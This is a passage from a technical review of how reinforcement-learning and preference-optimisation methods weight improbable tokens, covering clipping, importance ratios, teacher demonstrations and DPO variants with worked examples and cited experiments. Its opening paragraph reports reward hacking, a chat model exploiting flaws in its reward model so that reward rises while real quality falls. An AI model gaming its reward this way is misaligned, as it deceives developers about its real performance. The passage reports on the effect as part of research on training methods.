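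Qi and colleagues also trained a chat model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with rewards from a second model that scores answers. After 150 steps, its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of open-ended answers, had risen from 59.4 percent to 80.9 percent with DPPO and 77.1 percent with GRPO. But a looser gate also speeds up learning from the reward's mistakes, and with further training the reward kept rising while the AlpacaEval score fell. Qi and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking, meaning that the model was exploiting flaws in the scoring.

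### Relaxing one side or both

Qi and colleagues tested the effect of clipping by removing it only for tokens whose probability under μ was below a threshold. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the problems from *DAPO*, using GRPO with Clip-Higher as the baseline. Removing clipping for tokens with probabilities below 0.1 made the reward rise considerably faster. In the baseline, most of the clipped tokens had probabilities below 0.15.

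They then removed the limits one at a time for the same tokens. Removing only the upper limit, which stops rewarded tokens from rising, kept entropy high but did little to speed up learning. Removing only the lower limit, which stops penalised tokens from falling, made early learning much faster, but entropy later collapsed and the reward dropped. Removing both limits made learning fast and sustained.

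Most of the gain in speed came from letting the model suppress improbable tokens in wrong answers. This counts against the view that clipping does harm mainly by holding back rare successes, since removing the upper limit alone should then have helped a great deal. The upper limit still matters, because rewarded tokens need room to rise or the penalties will squeeze out all variety. The result also agrees with the finding in the title of *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025). DAPO's developers had left the lower limit alone because they feared that loosening it would drive some tokens' probabilities to zero.

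The experiment used one small model and measured average reward on mathematics problems. Rare successes on problems where the model is confidently wrong would barely affect that average, so removing the upper limit may help more on those problems than the reward curves show.

### The updates behind collapse

Even if clipping slows learning, removing it can make training collapse. Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on 1,460 mathematics problems it could already solve, so a stable algorithm should eventually reach 100 percent. Training with the full ratio as a weight and no clipping collapsed, as did CISPO, even though the learning rate was very low. In both cases, the gap between the generating program's probabilities and the training program's kept growing. DPPO kept the gap small and came close to a perfect score.

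They then looked for the smallest gate that would prevent the collapse, and found it was enough to cancel updates on penalised tokens whose probability had already fallen by at least 0.5 since the model generated them. At most 0.5 percent of updates met this condition. With a limit of 0.8, training still collapsed.

A token's probability can fall by 0.5 only if it was at least 0.5 at the start. The updates behind the collapse were therefore penalties on probable tokens, not rewards for improbable ones. Qi and colleagues suggest that strongly penalising a probable token can damage what the model has learned. On this evidence, a gate can keep training stable without restricting rewards for "Canberra". It would restrict penalties on a highly probable "Sydney", but only after a large fall in its probability within one round, and the next round would start from the new probability.

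The choice of reference policy also mattered. Many systems recompute the old probabilities with the training program and limit the change from those. A baseline in *Regularized Score Centering* (2026) similarly clips around a separately refreshed copy of the learner. When Qi and colleagues measured the change from recomputed probabilities, training collapsed with standard clipping, DPPO and the minimal gate. This suggests that much of the dangerous change comes from disagreement between the sampling and training programs rather than from learning.

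Training collapsed earlier with the ratio capped at 3 than with the full ratio, both without clipping and with clipping against recomputed probabilities. Qi and colleagues suspect that the cap mostly reduces the weight of unlikely tokens, whose ratios vary most, but they did not test this separately. Capping can't always cause collapse, since they used a default cap of 5 in their large experiments, including those with DPPO.

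MiniMax's success with CISPO is harder to reconcile with these collapses. Numerical precision may explain the difference. Qi and colleagues deliberately trained in a low-precision format to expose instability, whereas MiniMax had found and fixed a mismatch between its generating and training programs. If precision is the reason, CISPO may be safe only when the two programs agree closely.

### When improbable tokens dominate the update

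Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* that improbable tokens should get less weight. They prove that the size of a token's gradient at any layer lies between two bounds proportional to 1 − π, where π is the token's probability. The push on the token's own logit also scales with 1 − π. An update combines hundreds of thousands of tokens that share parameters, so tokens with large gradients can also change the probabilities of the others.

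They measured this while training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Updating only the tokens with probabilities below 0.25 changed the probabilities of tokens above 0.75 more than updating those probable tokens directly did. After a normal update, slightly less than half of the rewarded tokens above 0.75 had become more probable, although rewarding a token is meant to raise its probability.

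One of their two remedies multiplies each token's advantage by απ + (1 − α), where π is the token's probability. They use α = 0.3 on the puzzles and 0.1 on mathematics, so even the least probable tokens keep about 70 percent of their weight on the puzzles and 90 percent on mathematics. The other remedy, Lopti, keeps the token weights unchanged but updates the model first on tokens with probabilities up to 0.5 and then on the rest, so the second update can repair damage done by the first. When the order was reversed, training did worse than ordinary GRPO and eventually collapsed.

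On the puzzles, reweighting improved a 3-billion-parameter model's performance by 35.9 percent relative to GRPO, Lopti by 38.5 percent, and the two together by 46.2 percent. The gains were largest on the hardest puzzles. They were small on mathematics, where Qwen2.5-7B averaged 39.0 percent with GRPO on one training set, 40.0 with reweighting and 39.6 with Lopti. Values of α outside the range from 0.2 to 0.3 could do worse than GRPO on the puzzles.

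These results conflict with those of Qi and colleagues less than the papers' titles suggest. Reweighting discounts improbable tokens only slightly, and Lopti does not discount them at all. In the two-answer calculation, multiplying the standard push by Reweighting's factor of 0.3p + 0.7 lengthens the correction of "Canberra" from 7.9 to only 10.8 units of time.

Qi and colleagues ask when an improbable token's own update should stop, while Yang, Luo and colleagues want to limit that update's side effects on other tokens. Both papers find harm when updates move probable tokens too far or in the wrong direction. A developer could in principle remove the ratio limits for improbable tokens, limit penalties on probable ones and apply Lopti's ordering, but neither paper tests this combination.

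Yang, Luo and colleagues report that a modest discount on improbable tokens helps, but Qi and colleagues attribute earlier collapse to a similar discount caused by capping the ratio. The two discounts differ in timing, since a cap of 3 affects only tokens whose probability has more than tripled since the model generated them, while reweighting applies from the first update. It may be safer to discount every improbable token slightly than to heavily discount those whose probability is rising fastest.

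### Whether the ratio is needed

In PPO and GRPO, the ratio multiplies the push and determines when clipping cancels it. Zhang and colleagues tested these two effects separately by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on Countdown, a game in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. With two updates per batch, replacing the multiplier with 1 barely affected stability, but removing clipping made training unstable. The multiplier was also unnecessary in three variants of GRPO. In one of these, Dr.GRPO, clipping was unnecessary too, at least for the 300 steps of the test, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the variant's smaller updates.

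GRPO improved at first and then collapsed when it made only one update per batch, a setting in which clipping never takes effect. A small penalty for drifting from the original model did not prevent the collapse. Updates can therefore need some limit even when the training data comes from the current model.

As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose a gate that drops a whole answer if the average log-probability of its tokens is above −0.15, which corresponds to a typical token probability of about 0.86. This removes the answers to which the model assigns the highest probability, while most gates in fine-tuning do the opposite. On Countdown, training stayed stable even with one update per batch. On mathematics, average scores were within a point of GRPO's, and training took less time because it no longer required recomputing old probabilities.

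Several variations showed which answers caused the collapse. Dropping the same share of answers at random led to collapse within 100 steps, as did dropping only the probable answers with a positive advantage. Penalties on probable answers were therefore also harmful here. When Zhang and colleagues also dropped answers with a typical token probability below 0.6, the final reward was 0.71 instead of 0.72. Filtering out improbable answers did not improve stability in this experiment, although such answers were already rare.

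This gate works well for corrections in short answers. If the model answers "Canberra" at a probability of 0.001 and earns a reward, the answer gets its full weight. In a longer answer, averaging can cause the gate to drop the correction. Suppose a correct answer has sixty tokens, one with a probability of 0.001 and the other 59 with 0.99 each. The average log-probability is about −0.125, which is above the threshold, so the gate drops the entire answer, including the token the model had most to learn from.

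## Importance weights on data from older policies and other models

Clipping mainly concerns answers that the model wrote a few updates earlier, but reinforcement learning can also use answers from a much older version of the model or from a different, better-informed model. A better-informed teacher is a good source of corrections because it often gives answers that the learner would almost never sample. But the usual importance ratio, π/μ, divides the learner's probability of an answer by the teacher's, so it gives very little weight to the corrections that the learner most needs.

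### What exact weighting estimates

Suppose a teacher answers "Canberra" 90 percent of the time, while the learner still gives that answer a probability of 0.001.

| Answer | Teacher, μ | Learner, π | Weight, π/μ | μ × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.0011 | 0.001 |
| Sydney | 0.09 | 0.97 | 10.8 | 0.97 |
| Melbourne | 0.01 | 0.029 | 2.9 | 0.029 |

The last column shows how much each answer counts on average, which equals the learner's own probability for that answer. If "Canberra" earns a reward of 1 and the other answers earn 0, the average push on Canberra's logit is 0.9 × 0.0011 × 0.999, or about 0.001. This is p(1 − p), the same as if the learner had sampled its own answers. The teacher's probability cancels out, so a teacher that was right only 10 percent of the time would give the same average push.

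Importance weighting estimates how a small step in the parameters would change the learner's own expected reward. For a learner that says "Canberra" once in a thousand tries, a small step changes that reward very little, so the tiny weight is accurate. The discount on demonstrations comes from the objective, before any capping or clipping of the weights.

The teacher's data does reduce noise. When the learner samples for itself, one answer in a thousand gives the full push and the rest give none, so the standard deviation of the push is about 32 times its average. With the teacher's weighted answers, the standard deviation is a third of the average. The learner no longer has to wait to sample the right answer by chance, but the correction still takes 1,013 units of time in the two-answer calculation. Copying the teacher without weights would take about 9 units, even if the other tenth of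 its answers were all "Sydney".

Exact weights can also be very large. Each "Sydney" from this teacher gets a weight of almost eleven, and a longer answer's exact weight is the product of its tokens' ratios. A hundred tokens with a ratio of 1.2 each give a weight of about 80 million. A few answers can therefore dominate an update, a problem that truncation addresses.

### Truncation acts on the other side

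Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *IMPALA*, described a DeepMind system in which many actors play games and send their experience to a central learner. By the time the experience arrives, the learner may be several updates ahead of the policy that produced it. Their method for correcting this, V-trace, caps each ratio at a chosen level ρ̄:

ρ = min(ρ̄, π/μ)

The capped ratio multiplies the policy update. It also multiplies the error used to train a value function V, which estimates future reward and serves as the baseline for advantages. For a single decision with reward r, that error is ρ(r − V). V stops changing when the error averages zero over the data:

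Σ μ(a) · min(ρ̄, π(a)/μ(a)) · (r(a) − V) = 0

Moving μ inside the minimum turns each weight into min(ρ̄μ(a), π(a)). Solving for V then gives an average of the rewards in which each action counts in proportion to that minimum. V is thus the value of a third policy, with probabilities proportional to

min(ρ̄μ, π)

The same holds over many steps, with r replaced by the reward plus the discounted value of the next situation. The third policy is the learner's when there is no cap, and it approaches the behaviour policy as the cap approaches zero. V-trace also caps the ratios that carry later errors back to earlier steps, but that cap affects only how fast V converges.

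Suppose the learner gives two answers probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, and the behaviour policy gives them 0.8 and 0.2. With ρ̄ = 1, the smaller of the two policies' probabilities is 0.2 for each answer, so V-trace evaluates a policy of (0.5, 0.5). If only the first answer earns a reward of 1, V converges to 0.5, although the learner's true average is 0.2.

The cap lowers the second answer's ratio from 4 to 1. The correction, "Canberra", has a ratio of 0.25, which is already below the cap, so it is discounted equally with or without the cap. Truncation only affects answers that the learner favours more than the behaviour policy did, and the learner favours a teacher's correction less than the teacher did.

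Truncation also weakens the push on the right answer, because penalties on the wrong answer count for less and the inflated V makes the right answer look less surprising. In this example, the push on its logit falls from 0.16 to 0.10. For a learner at 0.001 and a teacher at 0.9, truncation reduces the push by only about 1 percent, since exact weighting has already removed nearly all of it. Truncation is not always a safe way to control noise either, since Qi and colleagues found that a cap made training collapse sooner.

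### Dropping data whose ratio looks wrong

Some methods discard suspicious data instead of capping its weight. One reason is that the programs that generate answers and those that compute gradients assign different probabilities to the same tokens, which makes ratios wrong even for fresh answers. Wu and Xu (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, measured this mismatch for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They sampled tokens with vLLM, a fast serving program, in a low-precision number format, and recomputed the probabilities at higher precision with Hugging Face software. Although the parameters were identical, the ratio differed from 1 by more than 0.05, a quarter of the usual clipping range, for 11.5 percent of the tokens.

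*Taming the Tail* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) explains why numerical errors affect improbable tokens most. If the errors shift each logit by at most ε, the logarithm of a token's probability shifts by at most about 2ε(1 − p). With ε = 0.1, the ratio for "Sydney" stays within about 0.6 percent of 1, while the ratio for "Canberra" can be anywhere from 0.82 to 1.22. A program is also more likely to pick a token whose probability it overestimates, so the errors on improbable tokens in the data tend to be overestimates. These errors add up in long answers.

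Their remedy removes extremely improbable tokens from the vocabulary at every step. A token stays if its probability is at least 2.3 millionths of the most probable token's, so "Canberra" is far above the threshold. Tokens below it would almost never appear in the model's own samples, so the rule has very little effect on on-policy training. In an experiment with Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics, plain training collapsed early, and capping the ratios did not close the gap between the two programs. Pruning the vocabulary kept the gap stable. Pruning combined with a mask on ratios beat plain training's best score on AIME 2025 by 26.55 percent.

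IcePop is a well-known ratio mask, but its developers, Guo, Sun and colleagues (2026), have since reported problems with it. For each token, IcePop divides the training program's probability by the generating program's, using the same parameters for both. If the ratio is outside a fixed range, the token contributes nothing to training. As training went on, the mask removed fewer tokens while the gap between the two programs' probabilities kept growing. Narrowing the range to between 0.4 and 5 made the gap grow dramatically. Guo and colleagues also concluded that the mask removes too many improbable tokens, because the ratios for those tokens are noisier and a fixed range doesn't account for this.

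With that narrower range, IcePop drops a token to which one program assigns a probability of 0.001 and the other 0.006, but keeps a token whose probability falls from 0.97 to 0.5. Its replacement, KPop, treats the vocabulary as two options, this token and everything else, and limits the KL divergence between the two programs in both directions. The divergence is about 180 times as large for the token IcePop keeps as for the one it drops. Qi and colleagues made the same objection to ratio clipping.

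Dropping single tokens may not be enough. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, list three sources of mismatch: different software, old data, and the routing in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks. A tiny numerical difference can change the route and make a probability jump. If the jump raises the ratio of a penalised token, clipping does not limit the weight on the penalty, which grows with the ratio.

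The paper's method discards a whole answer if the two policies' predictions diverge too much at any one position. The paper argues that the gap between the estimated and the true improvement depends on the position where they diverge most. For an answer of 4,096 tokens with a maximum KL divergence of 0.0001, the classical upper limit on that gap is 1,677, and the paper's new limits reduce it to 8.2. This is still more than the whole range of the reward, which never exceeds 1, so it gives little practical assurance.

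Discarding whole answers also removes long answers more often than short ones. If each token independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking the limit, the rule drops about 5 percent of 500-token answers and 34 percent of 4,096-token answers. A long solution that contains a rare but correct step could be discarded because of a numerical jump at an unrelated token. Li, Liu and colleagues acknowledge this length bias and propose a length-neutral variant.

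### How much old data can still teach

Stale data is the other reason for these rules. Zheng, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *Prosperity before Collapse*, stored each generated answer until the model had gone through 256 more updates and then trained on it once. With ordinary clipping, the model learned more slowly and ended up less accurate than with fresh data. Without clipping, accuracy rose well above that of the clipped run, and in some cases matched training on fresh data, before training collapsed. So the old answers still contained much of what the model needed, and clipping had been discarding part of it.

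In 90 million tokens from one of these runs, the further a token's ratio was from 1, the higher the average entropy. As with fresher data, clipping therefore mostly affected positions where the model was undecided rather than confidently wrong.

Their alternative, M2PO, applies its limit to the batch as a whole. It averages (log r)² over the tokens that an update would move further from the old policy, and drops the most extreme tokens until the average is at most 0.04. A token whose probability has risen fivefold has a value of 2.6, so one such token in 65 can stay if the others have not moved. M2PO dropped 0.06 percent of tokens over training, compared with 1.22 percent for clipping. Across six models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, it matched training on fresh data. A gate can evidently prevent collapse while dropping very few tokens if it responds to large movements of the whole batch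 and not to every large ratio.

All these masks are meant for the model's own answers and would be a poor choice for demonstrations. A ratio mask that keeps only ratios from 0.4 to 5 would drop the teacher's "Canberra", whose ratio is 0.0011. A rule that discards whole answers would drop the rest of the demonstration too.

### LUFFY: a partial remedy for the small weight

GRPO produces no signal on problems where all of the learner's own answers fail, so a teacher is most useful there. In *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) add one correct solution by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to seven answers from the learner. Their method, LUFFY, computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the average reward of the group of eight. The teacher's solution has an advantage of 0.875 if all seven of the learner's answers are wrong and zero if all seven are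 right, so it has less influence as the learner improves.

Yan and colleagues set μ to 1 in the importance ratios of the demonstration's tokens, so each ratio equals π. This barely changes the ratio for "Canberra", which is 0.001 instead of 0.0011.

In their experiments, this plain version learned quickly at first and then stalled. It strengthened the teacher's tokens that the learner already found likely and neglected the others, and entropy fell much faster than in on-policy training. To counter this, LUFFY replaces the ratio x with

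f(x) = x/(x + γ), with γ = 0.1

The weight on the push is the derivative of f multiplied by π:

w = γπ/(π + γ)²

For "Canberra", w = 0.0001/0.010201, or 0.0098, compared with 0.001 before. The shaping makes the weight nearly ten times larger, which is close to the maximum increase. For small π, the weight is approximately π/γ, so it is still proportional to the probability. The weight peaks at 0.25 when π is 0.1, and above about 0.22 it is lower than without shaping. At a probability of 0.9 it is only 0.09, so LUFFY also shifts emphasis away from tokens the learner already knows.

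Yan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 45,000 problems and averaged its accuracy over six sets of mathematics problems.

| Training | Mathematics average |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the demonstrations | 44.1 |
| On-policy reinforcement learning | 45.5 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 48.2 |
| Demonstrations in the group, weight π | 44.4 |
| The same with shaping | 47.8 |
| The same with shaping and no clipping (LUFFY) | 50.1 |

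With the plain weight, adding correct solutions from a much stronger model slightly lowered the average score. Shaping added 3.4 points, and removing the clipping on the learner's own answers added another 2.3. Without the stronger model's solutions, both changes lowered the score, to 42.0 with shaping and 44.9 without clipping. The benefit therefore depends on having those solutions. But the experiment can't separate the effects of the larger weight on improbable tokens and the smaller weight on probable ones.

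On tests outside mathematics, LUFFY averaged 57.8 percent, about the same as on-policy training at 57.3, while fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning averaged 44.8. Learning from the demonstrations LUFFY's way seems to have preserved other skills much better than imitating the demonstrations in full.

LUFFY's advantage was clearest with a weak model, LLaMA-3.1-8B. On a harder set of problems, the model's reward collapsed to zero under on-policy training but rose steadily with LUFFY. Averages like these don't show how many of the teacher's least expected steps the model learned.

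### OnePO: restoring the full weight

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *HuatuoGPT-3*, call the problem gradient starvation: the teacher's most informative tokens produce the weakest updates. Their method, OnePO, trains medical models on a mixture of their own and a teacher's answers. For the teacher's tokens, it uses the ratio

π / max(π_old, c), with c = 0.1

where π_old is the learner's probability at the start of the round. Dividing by π_old alone would give "Canberra" a weight of 1 at first, but clipping would stop its updates at 0.00128. The floor c lets it rise to 0.128.

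The floor alone would only reduce the starvation. The gradient of π/c is π/c times the gradient of log π, so the weight on "Canberra" would be only 0.01, about the same as in LUFFY. But when π_old is below c and the advantage is positive, OnePO also multiplies the term by c/π, computed from the current probability. The weight is then (π/c) × (c/π) = 1, multiplied by the advantage. This removes the starvation, as Chen and colleagues say, until the token reaches the clipping limit. The training code must hold c/π constant during the step, because if it differentiated that factor too, the product would be a constant and the token would have no effect.

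The table compares the rules in the two-answer calculation, with an advantage of 1 and no clipping.

| Rule for a teacher's token | Weight at p = 0.001 | Weight at p = 0.5 | Time from 0.001 to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio with μ = 1 | 0.001 | 0.5 | 1,013 |
| LUFFY | 0.0098 | 0.14 | 127 |
| OnePO, floor only | 0.01 | 1 | 103 |
| OnePO, floor and second factor | 1 | 1 | 7.9 |

Above the floor, OnePO divides by π_old, as if the learner had generated the teacher's token itself. This is not strictly importance weighting, because μ does not appear. OnePO performs clipped fine-tuning weighted by the advantage, rather than estimating the learner's own expected reward. With clipping, "Canberra" could pass 0.5 in seven rounds, compared with 26 for one of the learner's own answers under Clip-Higher.

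Chen and colleagues tested this with an invented drug. The teacher's answers gave the most powerful medicine of 2026 as "AHA-Medicine", a name the model could not have seen before. The average log-probability of the name's tokens was initially −6.97, equivalent to a probability of 0.0009 per token and almost the same as Canberra's. After eight steps, the equivalent probability was 0.99 with OnePO and 0.0013 without the second factor. The model learned the claim in seven steps with OnePO, but had not learned it after 100 steps without the second factor. This is unusually clear evidence that a small weight can keep a model from learning something stated plainly in its training data, though it concerns a single statement.

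The statement was also false. A rule that removes the discount on improbable tokens makes a model learn its teacher's errors as readily as its corrections. In this experiment, the model later learned to describe the drug as fictitious, but only because a judge that had the correct answer gave a reward of 0.5 for repeating the claim and 1 for recognising it as invented.

As a general safeguard, OnePO uses the teacher's answer only if its reward is higher than that of every answer the learner sampled for the same prompt. With eight samples, a learner that says "Canberra" with a probability of 0.001 almost never matches the teacher, so the teacher's answer is kept. At a probability of 0.1, at least one sample is right 57 percent of the time, and the teacher's answer is then left out. The safeguard depends on the reward being accurate, because an error that the reward favours would also be kept.

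In the main experiments, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 20,000 medical tasks and tested it on HealthBench, which grades answers to health questions against criteria written by physicians.

| Training with GPT-5 Chat as the teacher | HealthBench |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without a teacher | 59.8 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 63.6 |
| OnePO | 65.4 |
| OnePO without the second factor | 57.3 |
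| OnePO with c = 0 | 49.1 |
| OnePO, never dropping the teacher's answers | 52.7 |

Without the second factor, the teacher's answers made the model worse than having no teacher. Setting c to zero removes the floor and also switches off the second factor, since no probability is below zero, so the teacher's tokens get only ordinary clipping. This setting seems to do even more harm, but the harm can't be attributed to removing the floor alone. The value of the floor also matters, as the score fell to 58.3 at c = 0.01 and 60.2 at c = 0.5.

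Giving improbable tokens full weight did not cause unusual forgetting in OnePO. It scored 54.2 on an instruction-following test, compared with 48.8 for fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, and also did better on school mathematics. Fine-tuning also gives improbable tokens full weight, so OnePO's lead must come from something else, probably the rule for dropping the teacher's answers.

### Starting from the teacher's text instead of imitating it

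A learner can also benefit from a correct solution without training on its tokens. Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse your FLOPs*, argue that importance-weighted training is often unstable on solutions to which the learner assigns very low probability. Their method, PrefixRL, appends the first part of a correct solution (the prefix) to the problem and lets the learner finish it. The learner trains only on its own continuation, so the prefix has zero weight. The learner also trains on the original problems without prefixes.

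They chose problems on which almost none of 512 samples from the initial model were right, and kept sampling until they had one correct solution for each. Finding a solution of probability p takes 1/p samples on average, but the method does this search only once. In the paper's theory, the number of later updates grows only with the logarithm of the number of attempts. With a distilled version of Llama-3.1-8B, PrefixRL's final training reward was three times that of fine-tuning on the solutions and then applying reinforcement learning. It also reached the same reward twice as fast, even counting the computation used to find the solutions.

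Training only on problems with a borrowed beginning also improved performance on the same problems without one. This can happen only through shared parameters, because the model received no updates on the borrowed text. Borrowing a beginning works well when a long solution depends on one unlikely idea and the model can do the rest. It helps much less with a short factual answer. If the borrowed text includes "Canberra", the model gets no update on that word, and if the text stops just before it, the model still has to choose "Canberra" itself, which it does with a probability of 0.001.

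## Learning from pairs of preferred and rejected answers

A correction can also come as a comparison, in which an annotator sees two answers to the same question and prefers "Canberra" to "Sydney". Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular way to train on such pairs, starts by giving every pair the same weight, however improbable the preferred answer is. A pair's weight then falls as the preferred answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. If the model strongly favoured the rejected answer at the start, the weight can fall a long way before the preferred answer becomes the more probable of the two. Several later methods give less weight to pairs that are improbable or hard for the model. These methods do better on chat tests, but such tests show little about whether the model stopped making particular errors.

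### From a reward to a loss on pairs

Before DPO, developers usually trained a separate reward model on the comparisons. They then used reinforcement learning to make the language model earn a high reward r without drifting far from a frozen copy of itself, the reference model π_ref. A coefficient β sets the penalty for drifting. In the known solution to this problem, each answer's probability is its reference probability times e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turn that formula round to express the reward through the model itself:

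r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + a constant that depends only on the prompt

They also assume the Bradley–Terry model of comparisons, in which the chance that an annotator prefers one answer to another is the sigmoid σ of the difference in their rewards. The constant cancels in that difference. With y_w for the preferred answer and y_l for the rejected one, the implicit reward margin is

m = β [log(π(y_w)/π(y_l)) − log(π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l))]

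and the loss is −log σ(m). Each training step moves the parameters in the direction

β σ(−m) × [gradient of log π(y_w) − gradient of log π(y_l)]

For one-word answers, the bracket is a push of +1 on the logit of "Canberra" and −1 on that of "Sydney". The model's own probabilities cancel out, so the push does not shrink when the preferred answer is improbable, and only the weight σ(−m) varies. Rafailov and colleagues say this weight is higher when the implicit reward ranks the rejected answer above the preferred one, and they report that the model can degenerate without the weight.

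But the margin measures how far the model has moved from the reference, not which answer it favours. Training normally starts from the reference, so every pair starts with m = 0 and a weight of one half, whether or not the reference ranks it correctly.

### How far the loss falls before a ranking flips

Suppose the reference favours the rejected answer by 20 nats (natural-log units), making it about 485 million times as probable as the preferred one. A gap this large is ordinary for long answers, since a difference of 0.1 nats per token adds up to 20 over 200 tokens. With β = 0.1, the two answers become equally probable when the implicit margin reaches 2. By then the loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.127 and the weight from 0.5 to 0.12. Someone watching the loss would therefore think the pair was mostly learned while the model still favoured the rejected answer.

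The table extends the earlier two-answer calculation to DPO, again assuming that training moves the log ratio directly. If the reference model's log ratio favors the rejected answer by c, the two answers become equally likely after time (βc + e^(βc) − 1)/β². The last column compares this with the time it would take if the weight stayed at one half.

| Lead of the rejected answer | Margin at the tie | Loss at the tie | Weight at the tie | Slowdown |
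|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9 nats ("Sydney" over "Canberra") | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 1.2 times |
| 20 nats | 2 | 0.127 | 0.12 | 2.1 times |
| 50 nats | 5 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 | 15 times |
| 100 nats | 10 | 0.000045 | 0.000045 | 1,100 times |

DPO therefore barely delays a short correction, but it can greatly delay one between long answers. A smaller β removes most of this delay. At β = 0.01, a common setting in the experiments below, even a lead of 100 nats slows the correction by a factor of only 1.4. Unlike ratio clipping, DPO usually measures the model's movement from the same starting point for the whole run.

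Training can also reverse a ranking without teaching the model the answer. If it raises Canberra's logit and lowers Sydney's by equal amounts until they tie, each has a probability of 34 percent. The probability of Melbourne, which is not in the pair, rises from 2.9 to 32 percent.

Even perfect training can leave the rejected answer ranked above the preferred one. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, show that the ideal model multiplies the reference's odds for the preferred answer by (a/(1 − a))^(1/β), where a is the share of annotators who prefer it. The reference therefore acts as a prior that the annotators' agreement must outweigh. If the rejected answer leads by 20 nats under the reference and β = 0.1, the preferred answer ranks higher only if more than 88 percent of annotators choose it.

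### Rankings that training rarely reversed

Chen and colleagues measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which a model gives the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. Most of the open models they tested scored below 60 percent on common datasets. Zephyr-7B, a chat model, scored 54.5 percent before DPO and 54.3 percent after on one set of human comparisons, using the average probability per token. By their formula, perfect training would have produced a score between 86 and 100 percent, depending on β.

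They also trained three small, old models (GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B) on comparisons collected by Anthropic and followed 1,000 of the training pairs. With Pythia 2.8B, the loss fell steadily, but when the loss on held-out data was lowest, DPO had corrected less than 10 percent of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. Most of the progress came from widening the margins on pairs that were already in the right order.

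Many of these wrong rankings do not reflect false beliefs, because the total probability of an answer falls with every extra token and preferred answers tend to be longer. The pairs that were hardest to flip were much longer than the easy ones. A chat model will also almost never write either answer word for word. Early in training, ranking accuracy and the rate at which a judge preferred the model's own answers rose together, but later accuracy kept rising while that win rate fell. Ranking accuracy matters more for short factual answers, where it nearly determines what the model will answer.

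*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) proves that some policies improve on the reference but still favour the rejected answer, and that the gradient weakens as they approach a tie between the two answers. It describes training as trapped among these policies. In the calculation above, the weight never reaches zero and the preferred answer always overtakes the rejected one eventually, so "trapped" is a much better description when the rejected answer leads by 100 nats than when it leads by 20.

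Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, call the fading weight "premature satisfaction". A better reference only partly fixes this, because even one that had already gone through preference training misranked about 45 percent of the pairs in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset. Their method, HyPO, treats the reference's log ratio as zero on only the misranked pairs. If the rejected answer leads by 20 nats, the weight then starts at 0.88 and is still 0.5 when the two answers tie, which cuts the time to reach the tie by about two thirds.

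HyPO's win rate was 41.2 percent higher than DPO's, in relative terms, averaged over two tests of open-ended answers. Pushing harder on pairs that the reference model ranks wrongly therefore improved the models' answers overall. The win rates do not measure how many rankings HyPO reversed.

### Weighting pairs by the probability of their answers

Preference datasets often contain answers written by other models. Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *WPO*, wanted to imitate on-policy training with such data. If the current model sampled pairs of answers and kept those that the dataset had labelled, each pair would turn up in proportion to π(y_w)π(y_l). Weighted Preference Optimization (WPO) therefore multiplies the DPO loss by

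w(y_w) × w(y_l)

where w(y) is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. By default, the method first divides each token's probability by the average probability of a token the model would sample at that point, so that the model's own answers get weights near 1. The code holds both weights constant during the step. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that this is not a correct off-policy correction, but reports that it consistently improved on DPO anyway.

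With one-word answers, w is 0.0011 for "Canberra" and 1.03 for "Sydney", so the gate removes 99.9 percent of the correction. It removes much less from longer answers because w is averaged over tokens. If "Canberra" is the only improbable word among sixty and the other tokens have weights of 1, w is 0.89. WPO therefore mostly discounts answers whose wording is improbable throughout under the model.

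Zhou and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 63,000 UltraFeedback pairs written by other models, then tested them on AlpacaEval 2.0. Averaged over five runs, Mistral-7B's length-adjusted win rate was 20.6 percent with DPO and 24.4 percent with WPO. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it was 28.2 percent with DPO and 33.8 percent with WPO.

They then tried each half of the weight separately. Weighting only by the rejected answer's probability worked about as well as the full method. Weighting only by the preferred answer's probability did worse than the full method every time, and worse than plain DPO in most settings. The benefit thus came mainly from giving little weight to pairs whose rejected answer the model would hardly ever give. Discounting improbable preferred answers, which is what delays corrections, contributed little. In the Canberra example, weighting by the rejected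 answer alone would leave the correction at full strength, because the model tends to say "Sydney".

### Favouring pairs that already have the right order

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *FocalPO*, start from the finding that DPO seldom repairs wrong rankings and conclude that training should spend less effort on them. With p = σ(m), their loss is −p^γ log p, where γ is 0.05. Differentiating it gives the weight

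p^γ (1 − p)(1 + γ log p)

compared with 1 − p for DPO. They also tested the opposite emphasis, multiplying the DPO loss by 1 − p.

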